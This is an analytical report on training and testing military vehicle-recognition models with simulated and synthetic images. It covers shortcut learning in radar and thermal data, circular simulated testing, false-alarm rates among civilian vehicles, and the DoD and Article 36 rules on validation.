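Rendered images also share faults that don't depend on the vehicle shown. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall lighting to fine ones that carry texture and sharp edges. In *PASTA*, Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022) compared images from the game Grand Theft Auto V with three sets of real street photographs. The strength of the fine patterns varied less across the game images than across the photographs. They suspect the cause is the game's limited textures, since one stretch of road in a game looks much like another.

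Their remedy multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random number with an average of 1. The spread of that number (its standard deviation) grows as the patterns get finer:

σ = (2α · √((m² + n²) / (H² + W²)))^k + β

Here m and n are the pattern's vertical and horizontal frequencies, and H and W are the image's height and width. With the paper's settings (α = 3, k = 2, β = 0.25), the spread is 0.25 for the broadest patterns and 9.25 for the finest. This barely changes the broad patterns but makes the fine ones almost useless as a cue.

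They tested this on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, scored by how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. Trained on unaltered game images, it scored 73.5% on game images and 29.0% on real streets. The random changes raised the real-street score to 44.1%, recovering about a third of the loss. The altered images look no more realistic, so the changes probably helped by stopping the network from relying on fine detail that the game renders too uniformly. This is good evidence of a shortcut in street scenes. Nobody has yet shown which rendering artefacts, if any, a military detector relies on, and Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest such shortcuts only as a possible reason why a few real photographs help so much.

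Artefacts in generated images do more harm when the classes are similar. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) trained classifiers on real photographs with increasing amounts of generator artefacts added. Even the smallest amount lowered accuracy in telling aircraft types apart, while accuracy on broad categories of everyday object held up until the alteration reached a strength of about 0.5. Photographs altered that strongly were full of artefacts but still showed the engines in the right arrangement, and they trained a much better aircraft classifier than fully generated images did. This indicates that wrong details in the generated images lowered accuracy further, beyond the effect of the artefacts. Tanks are more like aircraft types than everyday objects in this respect.

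People are poor judges of these artefacts. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an experiment in which four recent generators recreated eight classes of photographs. A neural network separated the real images from the generated ones with very high confidence, although people could not easily do so. A classifier then trained on generated images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones did badly on real images, and no check that used only generated images could have revealed this. That training setup was contrived, but Peng and colleagues found a similar hidden failure after ordinary training on rendered images.

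### When only some types have real images

A force often has thousands of real images of its own vehicles but only synthetic images of an opponent's. A network trained on that mixture can learn to classify anything that looks real as one of the force's own vehicle types.

Civilian researchers have observed this shortcut. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a classifier that learns new kinds of object in stages, training at each stage on real photographs of the newest kinds and generated images of the older ones. When tested on real photographs of the older kinds, the classifier tended to assign them to the newest, the only kinds it had seen in real photographs at that stage.

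Shaya (2026), in the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a similar effect for radar, with viewing angle in place of realism. All the images were real and came from the ATRNet-STAR set of 40 civilian vehicle types. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 types at two depression angles and images of the other ten at only the first angle, then tested it at the second. He rotated the groups so that each type was once among the ten without images at the second angle. For comparison, he also trained networks with no images at the test angle.

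| Gap between the angles | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types | Images of missing types given the name of one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

At the larger gaps, the network recognized the missing types much less accurately when the other types were well covered. Shaya attributes this to the network treating the look of the second angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. Accuracy on those 30 was between 69% and 86%, so the network would have seemed to a user to work well at that angle.

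If a detector uses realism as a shortcut, as it can with viewing angle, it could mistake a real enemy tank for a friendly one when only friendly types have real training images. Adding synthetic images of the friendly vehicles probably wouldn't fix this, because "looks real" would still point only to friendly types. Shaya's 30 types had images at both angles, and the shortcut appeared anyway. A developer could expose the shortcut by withholding real photographs of one of TNO's 15 types from training and counting how often the detector mistook that type for one of the other 14.

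### Finding a misleading cue in thermal images

Developers can sometimes find out which part of an image misled a network and change the simulation to correct the error. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, working at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain with the US Army Research Laboratory. They used the night-time images from a US Army set of thermal videos, which shows eight vehicle types at distances of 1,000 to 2,000 metres. Six types are military, and the other two are a civilian pickup truck and a civilian sport utility vehicle (SUV).

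The researchers trained a small detector on 9,000 real images in which the vehicles faced within 20 degrees of two opposite directions. They tested it on real images of vehicles turned about 90 degrees from those directions. They used the Unity game engine and free 3D models from the internet to make 9,000 simulated images covering the missing orientations. They set the brightness of each surface by hand to roughly match the real images.

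| Training images | mAP on real images |
|---|---|
| Real only | 0.900 |
| Real and simulated | 0.946 |
| Real and simulated, with a more realistic SUV | 0.957 |
| Real and simulated, with a less realistic ZSU-23-4 | 0.957 |
| Real and simulated, with both changes | 0.961 |

The first simulated images removed many false alarms on empty background, but with them the detector confused vehicles with one another slightly more often. It mistook 57 images of the SUV and 66 of the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun for a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier.

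To find the cause, the group used SHAP, which hides random parts of an image, records how the detector's score changes, and averages the result over 1,000 masks. The resulting maps showed that the detector identified real BTR-70s partly by the hot exhaust at the rear. The SUV's warm bonnet appears in a similar place when the two vehicles face nearly opposite ways, as does the ZSU-23-4's hot engine panel at some angles.

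The group corrected one error by making the simulation more realistic and the other by making it less realistic. The simulated SUV had reflections that the real one lacked, so the group made its surface duller. The detector then relied more on the SUV's side and rear, which distinguish it from the BTR-70, and the number of SUVs mistaken for BTR-70s fell from 57 to 24. For the ZSU-23-4, the group deliberately made the engine much darker than it is in reality, which stopped the detector relying on a hot spot that both vehicles have. Each change raised mAP by about the same amount.

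The gain from the corrections is small, and part of it may come from tuning the simulation to the test set, because the group computed its maps on images from that set. The method needs real images of the vehicles to show which confusions occur. A force that has only simulated images of a vehicle could use SHAP to see which parts of an image its detector relies on, but it could not tell whether the real vehicle has the same hot spots.

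### Radar models that recognise the background

Models learn shortcuts from real images too. The best-documented case is MSTAR, where a network can identify many vehicles by the ground around them. Shaya traces the finding to Schumacher and colleagues, who warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images shared the same clutter. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that the MSTAR images of one vehicle type often share one background. All the ground is flat grass, but differences in the height, density and moisture of the vegetation change the ground's radar echo.

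Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, blacked out parts of the test images given to a trained network. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when they removed the vehicle, and almost as far, to 33%, when they removed the ground. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the network had never trained on images with blacked-out areas.

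Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the ground each contributed to a correct answer. They used the Shapley value, which averages how much the network's score rises when a region is added to each possible combination of the others. In a simplified, invented example with two regions, suppose the score is 0 with neither, 8 with the vehicle alone, 6 with the ground alone and 10 with both. The ground adds 6 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 4. The vehicle adds 8 or 4, an average of 6, so the ground's contribution is 40% of the total.

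They applied this to eight networks, four of which appear here:

| Network | Credit to the ground | Credit to the vehicle | Credit to the shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

Of the eight networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy and relied most on the ground around the vehicle. A developer choosing by MSTAR score would therefore have chosen the network most likely to fail at another site. For four vehicle types, the vehicle itself lowered A-ConvNet's score for the correct type.

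Li and colleagues traced part of the networks' reliance on the ground to the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground, which differs between vehicle types but is nearly the same for each type in training and test images. When they randomized this contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, though the larger networks still used its texture.

To find out how much information the background holds, Shaya then trained and tested networks on images with the same area removed. He cut a central square 96 pixels wide from the 128-pixel-wide MSTAR images, leaving only a frame of grass.

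| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle and nearby ground only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The Chinese set includes five kinds of scene, but a network can still identify most of the vehicles from the background alone when the training and test images come from the same scenes. For the last row, the network trained on sandstone and bare soil and was then tested on factory, city and woodland scenes. The background misled it in these new scenes, and removing most of the background raised accuracy by 8 points. Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. The pretrained network scored 4 to 6 points higher on the background alone and only 16.8% on whole images from new scenes.

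Camus's group draws the ground in its training images at random, so its networks cannot learn to identify a tank by the ground around it. Simulation can therefore remove a bias that real data would pass on. However, the background does not explain why these models score about 88% on MSTAR when models trained on real images score 99%. Shaya cites an experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which a network scored 97.6% on whole images and 97.2% on the vehicle alone. Errors in the simulated vehicles and MSTAR's repeated use of the same vehicles are more likely reasons for the gap.

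Adding real images to a simulated set can bring back background bias. TNO repeated each of its few photographs many times during training. If both photographs of a Leopard show it on the same training ground, the detector can learn to recognize the ground instead of the tank. This might be one reason why results varied so much with the choice of photographs, though the group did not test it. Cropping radar images closely around the vehicle reduces the problem, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that researchers crop to different sizes, so some background remains.

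### Vehicles that nobody modelled

A classifier trained on ten vehicle types always answers with one of the ten. If it receives an image of a tractor, it gives the tractor a military name. A detector can treat an object as background, but only if its training has prepared it to ignore objects of that kind. Whether a test reveals such errors depends on what the test set contains, and the usual sets contain few civilian vehicles:

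| Dataset | Sensor | Military types | Civilian types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Radar | 10, including a truck and a bulldozer | None |
| SAMPLE | Radar, real and simulated | 10 | None |
| TNO's web photographs | Visible light | 15 | None |
| US Army thermal videos | Thermal and visible light | 6 | 2 (pickup truck, SUV) |
| ATRNet-STAR | Radar | None | 40 |

Only the thermal test set contains both military and civilian vehicles, and the detector mistook a civilian SUV in it for an armoured carrier. The other test sets cannot reveal that error. Radar researchers can't simply combine MSTAR with ATRNet-STAR to get both kinds of vehicle, because different radars recorded the two sets and a network could learn to tell military from civilian vehicles by differences between the sensors.

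Damage and improvised armour are harder to study because none of these datasets labels them. The closest evidence is that Camus's network, trained on real images, lost accuracy on T-72s and BMP-2s with different equipment. A metal cage over a turret changes a tank much more than a missing fuel drum does, and fast radar simulators reproduce the cage's many thin bars badly.

For cameras, the common remedy of randomizing textures and lighting could make matters worse. It pushes a network to rely on the vehicle's outline, which cages, nets and branches change. A detector trained this way might handle new paint better than an added roof structure, but these studies did not test that.

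A detector that still recognises a wrecked tank will report a target that no longer matters. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the operator wants to know. A detector trained only on simulated images of intact vehicles cannot learn to tell them from wrecks.

### False alarms when targets are rare

Civilian vehicles matter so much because they usually outnumber military ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that a drone surveys an area with 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Its detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of the civilian ones. It reports 9 real targets and 20 false ones, so 20 of its 29 alerts are wrong. In general:

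precision = (r × M) / (r × M + f × C)

Here M and C are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles, r is the recall, and f is the share of civilian vehicles that cause a false alarm.

If the false-alarm rate rises to 4%, 40 of 49 alerts are wrong. Finding every military vehicle would hardly help, because at the 2% rate the operator would still receive 20 false alerts and 10 correct ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alerts to be correct.

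A test with 100 civilian vehicles would produce about 2 false alarms at a 2% false alarm rate and 4 at a 4% rate, too few to tell the rates apart. A test with 1,000 would produce about 20 or 40, which makes the difference easier to detect. Simulation could supply that many vehicles, but results from a dozen clean car models would be weak evidence about performance on a real road with trailers, combine harvesters and overloaded vans.

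A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but can miss too many real targets, as happened when Berndt's group added simulated images to its full set of photographs.

### Shared 3D models and shared errors

Two systems from different companies can catch each other's errors only if they make different mistakes. In the example above, suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first, and the operator sees only the vehicles both report. If their errors are independent, the pair finds about 8 of the 10 military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 0.04% of the civilian ones, or fewer than one vehicle in 1,000. If they make exactly the same errors, the operator gets the same 9 correct and 20 false alerts as with one detector.

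Some evidence suggests that systems built from the same data or 3D models share errors. Li's group tested eight networks with different designs and between 0.3 million and 28 million parameters, and all of them learned to use the ground in MSTAR images. When Camus and colleagues combined two simulators that used the same 3D models, overall accuracy rose, but the networks still confused the T-72 with the T-62.

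Different developers may well use the same 3D models without knowing it. Camus and colleagues and Mital's group both took their models from the internet. Few good models of any one vehicle are likely to exist, so two companies could easily start from the same file and share its errors, such as a misplaced fuel drum. Developers who generate images with the same diffusion model would also share its artefacts. This is inference, since none of these studies compared the errors of independently built systems.

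Researchers could fairly easily measure, for radar, how often networks trained on the same 3D models make the same errors. Two networks that each misclassify 13% of the 3,203 MSTAR test images would both be wrong on about 54 of them if their errors were independent. Some overlap beyond that is normal, because some images are hard for every network. Comparing a pair of networks that share 3D models with a pair that do not would show how much the shared 3D models add to the overlap. If they add a lot, an opponent who finds a vehicle modification that defeats one system may defeat several with it.

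### Which errors a person would also make

None of the studies gave people and models the same images, so their errors can only be compared by cause. A person could easily confuse a T-62 with a T-72, especially at a distance, and might take a warm bonnet for an exhaust in a small, blurred thermal image. But nobody would identify a howitzer by the moisture of the grass, or decide that a tank is friendly because the picture looks like a real photograph. Shortcuts of this kind can cause errors on images that look easy, so an operator who judges the model's reliability by how clear the picture is will trust it on some images that it gets wrong.

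How well an operator can catch a wrong label depends on the sensor. Most people can see that a tractor is not a howitzer in a daylight photograph, but Belloni and colleagues point out that an untrained person cannot tell vehicles apart in radar images, so a wrong label there will often pass unless a specialist checks it.

Shaya proposes a rule for deciding when to pass an image to an analyst. The viewing angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the angles of the nearest training images for each candidate vehicle type and refer the image when the gap is large. The rule does not require a better network. It covers only viewing angle, because no sensor measures how far a cage, a wreck or an unfamiliar field is from the training data.

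## Using simulation to test a finished model

Developers can also use simulated images to look for errors in a trained model. Testing places stricter requirements on the simulator than training does, because scores on the simulated images must predict scores on real ones. Training images can be useful even when they look nothing like a real scene, as long as they improve the model's performance on real images. A simulator that makes every vehicle slightly too easy to see may do little harm in training, but it makes test scores too high.

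Simulated tests are attractive because the tester controls the scene. In recorded footage, conditions change together. Night videos may come from a different road, with less traffic and another type of vehicle, so a lower score at night has several possible causes. A simulator can render the same tank on the same road at noon and at midnight, changing only the time of day. It can also stage scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film, such as a vehicle on fire or a tank half hidden by a bus full of people. In their review, Hofmeijer and colleagues list extreme weather, unusual arrangements of objects, heavy occlusion and sensor faults as cases that real test sets seldom contain in useful numbers. They also note that researchers have studied simulated testing far less than simulated training.

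Deng gives an example of a weakness that testers look for. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory found that a classifier did worst on images taken from directly above an object and improved as the camera's angle became shallower. They suspected that the classifier had learned from pictures taken at ground level. With synthetic images, a tester can vary the angle in steps and compare several models on the same images before choosing one.

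### A test of partly hidden cars

Work on civilian cars at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Tübingen provides good evidence that synthetic tests find real weaknesses. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) built 1,200 road scenes, each with two cars close together. They set each car's position, angle, type and colour, and used a diffusion model to fill in the surroundings. They generated nine images of each scene and took the median result, so that a single odd image could not count as a weakness of the detector.

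Their measure is the detector's average shortfall in confidence that a correctly placed box contains a car, so lower is better. Of the five detectors they compared, YOLOv5x6 had the highest mAP on a standard set of real photographs, at 54.1%, but its shortfall on the controlled scenes was 31.5%. Faster R-CNN had an mAP of only 46.7% but a shortfall of 11.2%. The measure may explain part of this reversal, because detectors differ in how much confidence they report for detections of the same quality.

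Small changes to a scene could create or remove an error. Faster R-CNN mistook a black sports car behind a green SUV for a boat, but recognised it once the researchers changed the car's colour. A set of ordinary photographs would be very unlikely to contain both versions of the scene.

To check that such findings carry over to real images, the group needed real scenes in which only the degree of occlusion changed. No such dataset existed, so they cut cars out of photographs and slid one in front of another, which gave 600 frames with six backgrounds. They then compared the effect of occlusion on several detectors in these frames and in the generated scenes. The rank correlation, averaged over the degrees of occlusion, was 0.91. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when two lists put their items in the same order.

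The figure is encouraging, but the comparison used only side views and tested only one factor. Its "real" frames were also composites, without the shadows and reflections that two neighbouring cars would cast on each other. Rank correlation also does not measure the size of an effect. If heavier occlusion raised the miss rate from 5% to 10% in the generated images and from 20% to 60% in the real ones, the rank correlation would be perfect, but the simulated test would badly understate the effect of occlusion.

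### Copying real roads in a simulator

*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader comparison by TNO, partly funded by the Dutch defence ministry. The researchers tested a small and a large version of YOLOv8 on real road scenes and on simulated copies of them. Both versions had been trained on ordinary photographs, not simulated images.

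Five of the scenes came from KITTI, the German street dataset, which has a public set of virtual copies. Both detectors did best on the forest road and worst on the busy urban intersection, in both the real and simulated video. The order of the three scenes in between differed between real and simulated video, so the rank correlation was 0.7 for each detector. The small detector scored 0.70 on the real video of a crowded urban scene and 0.55 on its virtual copy.

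Some of the mismatch came from the real data. The people who labelled the real videos left out many partly hidden cars, so when a detector found one, it counted as a false alarm. The simulator labelled every car, including some that a person could hardly see, and these counted as misses when the detector didn't find them. The simulated copies were also incomplete. In one frame, the simulated road has three cars and the real one has at least five. Testers who treat the real score as the truth can therefore blame the simulator for faults in the labelling.

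For the second comparison, the group rebuilt an intersection in Eindhoven in the Unity game engine, using aerial imagery and public 3D models of the buildings. They matched the simulation to four real videos with different light and weather, labelled 60 frames from each video, and generated 1,000 simulated frames per condition. The scores are average precision at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25.

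| Detector and images | Daylight | Daylight and rain | Night | Night and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector, real | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Small detector, simulated | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Large detector, real | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Large detector, simulated | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Between a dry day and a rainy night, the small detector's score fell by a similar amount in reality (0.14) and in simulation (0.17), but the drop had a different cause in simulation. In the real videos, darkness alone lowered the score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.11. In the simulation, darkness lowered the score by 0.19, and adding rain raised it by 0.02. A developer relying on the simulated results would film dry nights, where the detector already worked, and neglect rainy nights.

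The real figures are also uncertain because each condition rests on 60 frames from one video. The drop on the rainy night could partly reflect the traffic that evening. However, the group had adjusted the reflections on the wet road to match the videos, and the result looked realistic.

In civilian driving research, simulated results also match real ones only in part. Fokkinga's group describes SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset with more than 2.5 million labelled frames, on which detectors lost accuracy in bad conditions much as they did on real footage. But the detectors did best under overcast skies in the real footage and under clear skies in the simulation.

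### Estimating accuracy on rare cases

Synthetic test data can also fill gaps in a real test set. If a test set contains only 20 examples of a rare type and the model gets 16 right, its true accuracy on that type could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the low 90s in percent. Van Breugel and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the available real data, draw extra examples of the rare group from it, and test the model on those. They also shift the generated data towards conditions in which the model may later be used. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that this gave better estimates for small groups and shifted conditions than the limited real data.

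The experiments used tables of records, such as medical and census data. Images of vehicles are much harder to generate correctly, and for a vehicle with no real images, the generated test images would show only a guess at its appearance.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

Fokkinga's detectors had learned from real photographs, so the simulated streets were new to them. In Eindhoven they scored lower on simulated images than on real ones in all eight comparisons. A model trained on simulated images is likely to score higher in simulation than on real images. If its test images come from the same simulator, they omit the same things as its training images, so the score does not reflect those omissions. In an extreme case, Peng and colleagues' network correctly classified 99.9% of new renders but 28.1% of real photographs.

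The following example uses invented figures. A force trains a tank detector in a simulator and tests it on 2,000 new images from the same program, each with one tank. The 3D model shows the tank as it left the factory, and the detector finds 96% of the simulated tanks. In the field, 60% of the real tanks carry a metal cage over the turret. The detector finds 90% of the tanks without cages and 40% of those with them, so its real recall is:

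0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

Random variation in the simulated score is less than one percentage point either way. Rendering 200,000 test images would make that variation ten times smaller, but the score would still be about 96% and would still measure the wrong quantity. Changing the light, weather and viewing angle would not expose the problem either, because every image would still show a tank without a cage.

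A test can be circular even when the test images are partly new. Camus and colleagues tested their radar models on new simulated ground but used the same 3D vehicle models as in training, so the scores don't measure the effect of errors in those vehicle models.

### Partial remedies

Testing in a second simulator helps if other people built it. In the example, a second team makes its own 3D model of the tank from different photographs, and the detector's score falls from 96% to 91%. The drop shows that the detector had relied partly on quirks of the first 3D model or renderer. If the second team also left out the cage, the test would miss the larger problem. Two simulators are also less independent if both teams use the same downloaded 3D model or the same approximations of the physics.

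The strongest check is to test the model on real images that its developers have never seen, and the number required can be small. With 50 real images of 50 different tanks, the detector in the example would find about 30, and random variation would put the measured recall between roughly 46% and 74%. That range is too wide to distinguish 60% from 70%, but it rules out 96%. Fifty frames from one video of one tank would not be enough, because they mostly repeat the same measurement.

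The tester has to keep the test images away from the developers and report few results to them. If the developers see the score after every change, they will keep the changes that raise it, and the images will gradually become part of the training. The French group followed the right procedure in its single-blind radar trial but published no figures. A force with only a handful of real images also has to choose between testing and training on them. Training is tempting because even two photographs per target type can raise a detector's score a great deal.

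The remaining option is to check the simulator itself before trusting a test in it. A force can do this with vehicles that it owns:

1. Film a vehicle in several conditions and label the images carefully.
2. Copy each scene in the simulator.
3. Run the same detector on both versions and compare the scores condition by condition.
4. Compare two separate sets of real images from the same condition, to learn how much scores differ when no simulation is involved.

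The last step matters because a difference can be statistically significant without mattering in practice. On the forest road, the large detector scored 0.86 on the real video and 0.88 on the copy. Fokkinga's group compared the two frame by frame and found this difference highly significant. Neighbouring video frames also resemble each other, so the tests probably overstated how certain the results were.

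Rosenzweig and colleagues (2021), whose work the TNO paper reviews, proposed checking whether scores on simulated and real images rise and fall together, whether the errors are distributed alike, and whether a separate network can tell the two kinds of image apart. All these checks need real images. Fokkinga and colleagues tried to avoid the need for labelled ones by measuring how a detector's confidence changes with the vehicle's distance from the camera. The simulated and real patterns differed in most cases, and they concluded that nobody yet has a way to validate a simulated test without real data.

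Even a successful check of a simulator covers only the vehicles and conditions tested. A simulator that reproduces a Dutch truck in the rain may still get a foreign tank's engine heat or turret shape wrong.

Fokkinga's group therefore recommends simulation for narrower tasks. A tester can find a detector's rough limits by increasing blur, darkness or rain until it fails, or by lowering the quality of the 3D models. The results can also help decide where to collect scarce real data. If a simulated weakness turns out to be false, the result is a wasted recording session. The remaining risk is that simulation misses a real weakness, as it did with rain at night in the Eindhoven test.

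### Official testing rules

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests (DoD, 2023). The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, pointed out that the earlier wording was "ensure", which is stricter.

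The policy passage sets no minimum accuracy and no ratio of real to simulated tests. DoD summarises the update as requiring a weapon to have shown its performance "under realistic conditions", but it is unclear whether a good simulation is realistic enough. The requirement about adaptive opponents is particularly hard to meet by simulation alone, because a simulated opponent uses only the countermeasures the testers thought of. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it would probably not apply to a model that just sorts intelligence images.

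Separate rules govern the simulations. Under Instruction 5000.61, which DoD (2024) reissued in September 2024 to replace a 2009 version, a simulation goes through three steps. Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified. Validation checks how accurately it represents the real world for the intended use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use. In Manual 5000.102, DoD explains how to apply these steps to simulations used in operational and live-fire tests.

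Newer guidance encourages more simulation. DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on developmental testing of autonomous systems, recommends extensive modelling and simulation. It also covers tests that combine real equipment with simulated forces, adversarial testing, and data analysis to help validate models.

Title 10 of the US Code requires operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production, and an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count. Recognition software for small drones may not qualify as a major weapons programme.

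These rules address the circularity problem mainly through validation against real measurements. A force can validate the simulation of its own tank by driving the tank past a sensor. It has few real measurements of an opponent's newest tank, so the decision to accredit that simulation would have to rest largely on expert judgement and on results for other vehicles.

### Legal review of new weapons

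Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires member states to review every new weapon and determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts its own legal reviews. The article does not specify a test method, so a state may give its reviewers simulated results.

Reviewers of a weapon that relies on target recognition have to know whether it can distinguish military objects from civilian ones, and in which circumstances it stops doing so. Simulation seems well suited to finding those circumstances because it can vary them one at a time, but in the Eindhoven experiment it identified the wrong one. Simulated results are safer as grounds for restricting a weapon than for approving it. A failure in simulation gives reviewers a specific condition to check with real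 images, while a good score may only mean that the simulator left out what makes the task difficult.

### UNIDIR's reports

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published three reports relevant to testing. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, the first, Arthur Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), warns that battlefield data will always vary more than the sample developers use to build and verify a system. Holland Michel adds that soldiers can watch for errors found in testing, such as a camera mistaking trees for people. But they would have no reason to doubt a thermal sensor that mistook a cluster of radiators for people if no test had included radiators.

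In the 2023 primer, Deng describes how models exploit small discrepancies between synthetic and real data, and how a simulation can miss one-off events. He still thinks synthetic data is good for testing a model's limits because it can be finely controlled.

*Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, a 2024 report by Mantellassi, summarises a UNIDIR seminar with specialists from industry, universities and international organisations. Mantellassi reports that no international standard exists for making synthetic data or judging its quality, although the standards bodies IEEE and ISO have begun work. He also records the view that fixed test procedures for military use might be premature, because nobody yet knows the best practice. That is a reasonable argument for delaying detailed procedures, but a weak reason to delay a simple rule that developers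 must disclose where their test images came from.

Many states can't test synthetic data themselves and rely on private companies both to make it and to vouch for its quality. This can bring the circularity problem into procurement, because a company that supplies the model, the training images and the test images may never find an omission common to all three, even if it acts in good faith. Mantellassi calls for openness about the assumptions behind a dataset, including who made it, how and for what purpose. He adds that data made in one region should reflect conditions in the region where a force will use it. The most useful details for a buyer would be the source of the 3D models and the list of vehicle configurations.

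He also suggests that states could build shared synthetic datasets to train and test systems together without exchanging secret images. Each partner could use a shared set as a second simulator for testing, as long as the partners kept it out of their training data and did not all build on the same 3D models.

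## Evidence from armed forces and from the war in Ukraine

Several armed forces have openly paid for synthetic training images. Much less is public about how well the resulting models work in service, and most of that information comes from the organisations that sell or run them.

### Programmes that use synthetic data

The best-documented case is the French defence ministry's long-standing support for Scalian DS's MOCEM simulator. The company's published scores come from MSTAR and don't show whether any French radar in service uses a network trained on MOCEM images.

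The Dutch defence ministry has funded TNO's experiments and supplied 3D models for them. TNO has published results that are discouraging for anyone hoping to field a simulation-trained detector soon, and its willingness to publish them is a reason to trust its more favourable figures.

American researchers presented SAMPLE, the paired set of real and simulated radar images, in DSIAC's *Winter 2020 Vol 7 No 1* (2020), an issue of a US defence journal. Wylie (2023), in *Synthetic Data to be Delivered for Aided Target Recognition*, reports that AFWERX, the US Air Force's innovation arm, gave Applied Intuition a contract to generate synthetic images for training software that identifies and tracks adversary systems. In aided target recognition (AiTR), the software suggests targets and a person decides what to do about them. The award was a Phase III contract under a US programme for small businesses,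 the stage at which an agency pays for work that grew out of earlier research.

The Air Force meant to add these images to real ones, as TNO and Systematic did in their experiments. The announcement came before the work began, so it is evidence only that the Air Force wanted the images. If TNO's results apply here, any gain would have depended mostly on how many real images of each system the Air Force already had.

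The US Army's record is harder to interpret. Its Aviation and Missile Center has studied simulated thermal images with Lockheed Martin since 2020. Another Army laboratory, the C5ISR Center, leads the work on target recognition for small drones. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), by a public affairs writer at the centre, describes a trial with soldiers at Fort Irwin in California. A drone took off, searched an area and sent back the targets it had detected, all without further human control. A squad leader called it "a game changer". The program's lead said the Army had not yet fielded the technology.

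Since then the C5ISR Center has adapted the software with an operational unit and is planning a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, according to the US trade news site ExecutiveGov. The Aviation and Missile Center has joined the project, but it contributes software that lets drones work in teams, so its earlier work on simulated thermal images is not evidence that the recognition models were trained on such images. ExecutiveGov describes the training data as imagery of relevant targets gathered from a range of environments. That sounds like real footage, but it could include simulated images.

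Neither account gives the number of targets present, the number found or the number of false alarms. Fort Irwin and Yuma are both in desert, so even a very good result at Yuma would be weak evidence of performance in woodland, snow or a town.

### Which claims outsiders can check

| Programme or product | Published accuracy on real images | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| French radar simulation | About 88% on MSTAR | The test images are public, so other groups can run the same test |
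| TNO's detector for 15 types | Strict mAP of 0.338 without real photographs, up to 0.901 with 24 per type | The method and the reported scores, though the 3D models came from the defence ministry |
| Systematic's vehicle detector | Recall up from 20% to 41% with 21 photographs, down from 64% to 48% with 420 | The method, with one run per condition |
| Applied Intuition's Air Force contract | None at the time of the award | That the Air Force ordered the images |
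| ThermoAnalytics' training images | None behind its claim to produce millions of labelled images | The description of the physics |
| US Army recognition software for drones | None in the Army's account of the soldier trial | That soldiers tried it |

Systematic published an unfavourable result even though it is a commercial supplier. The other two suppliers make claims about supplying images but not about accuracy. A buyer could ask a supplier for the score on real images of vehicles that the supplier had never seen, and for the number of real images used in training.

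### Ukraine's labelled combat footage

While these programmes were under way, Ukraine built a large collection of real images. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that allies could train drone software on it. *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him describing "millions of annotated images collected during tens of thousands of combat flights".

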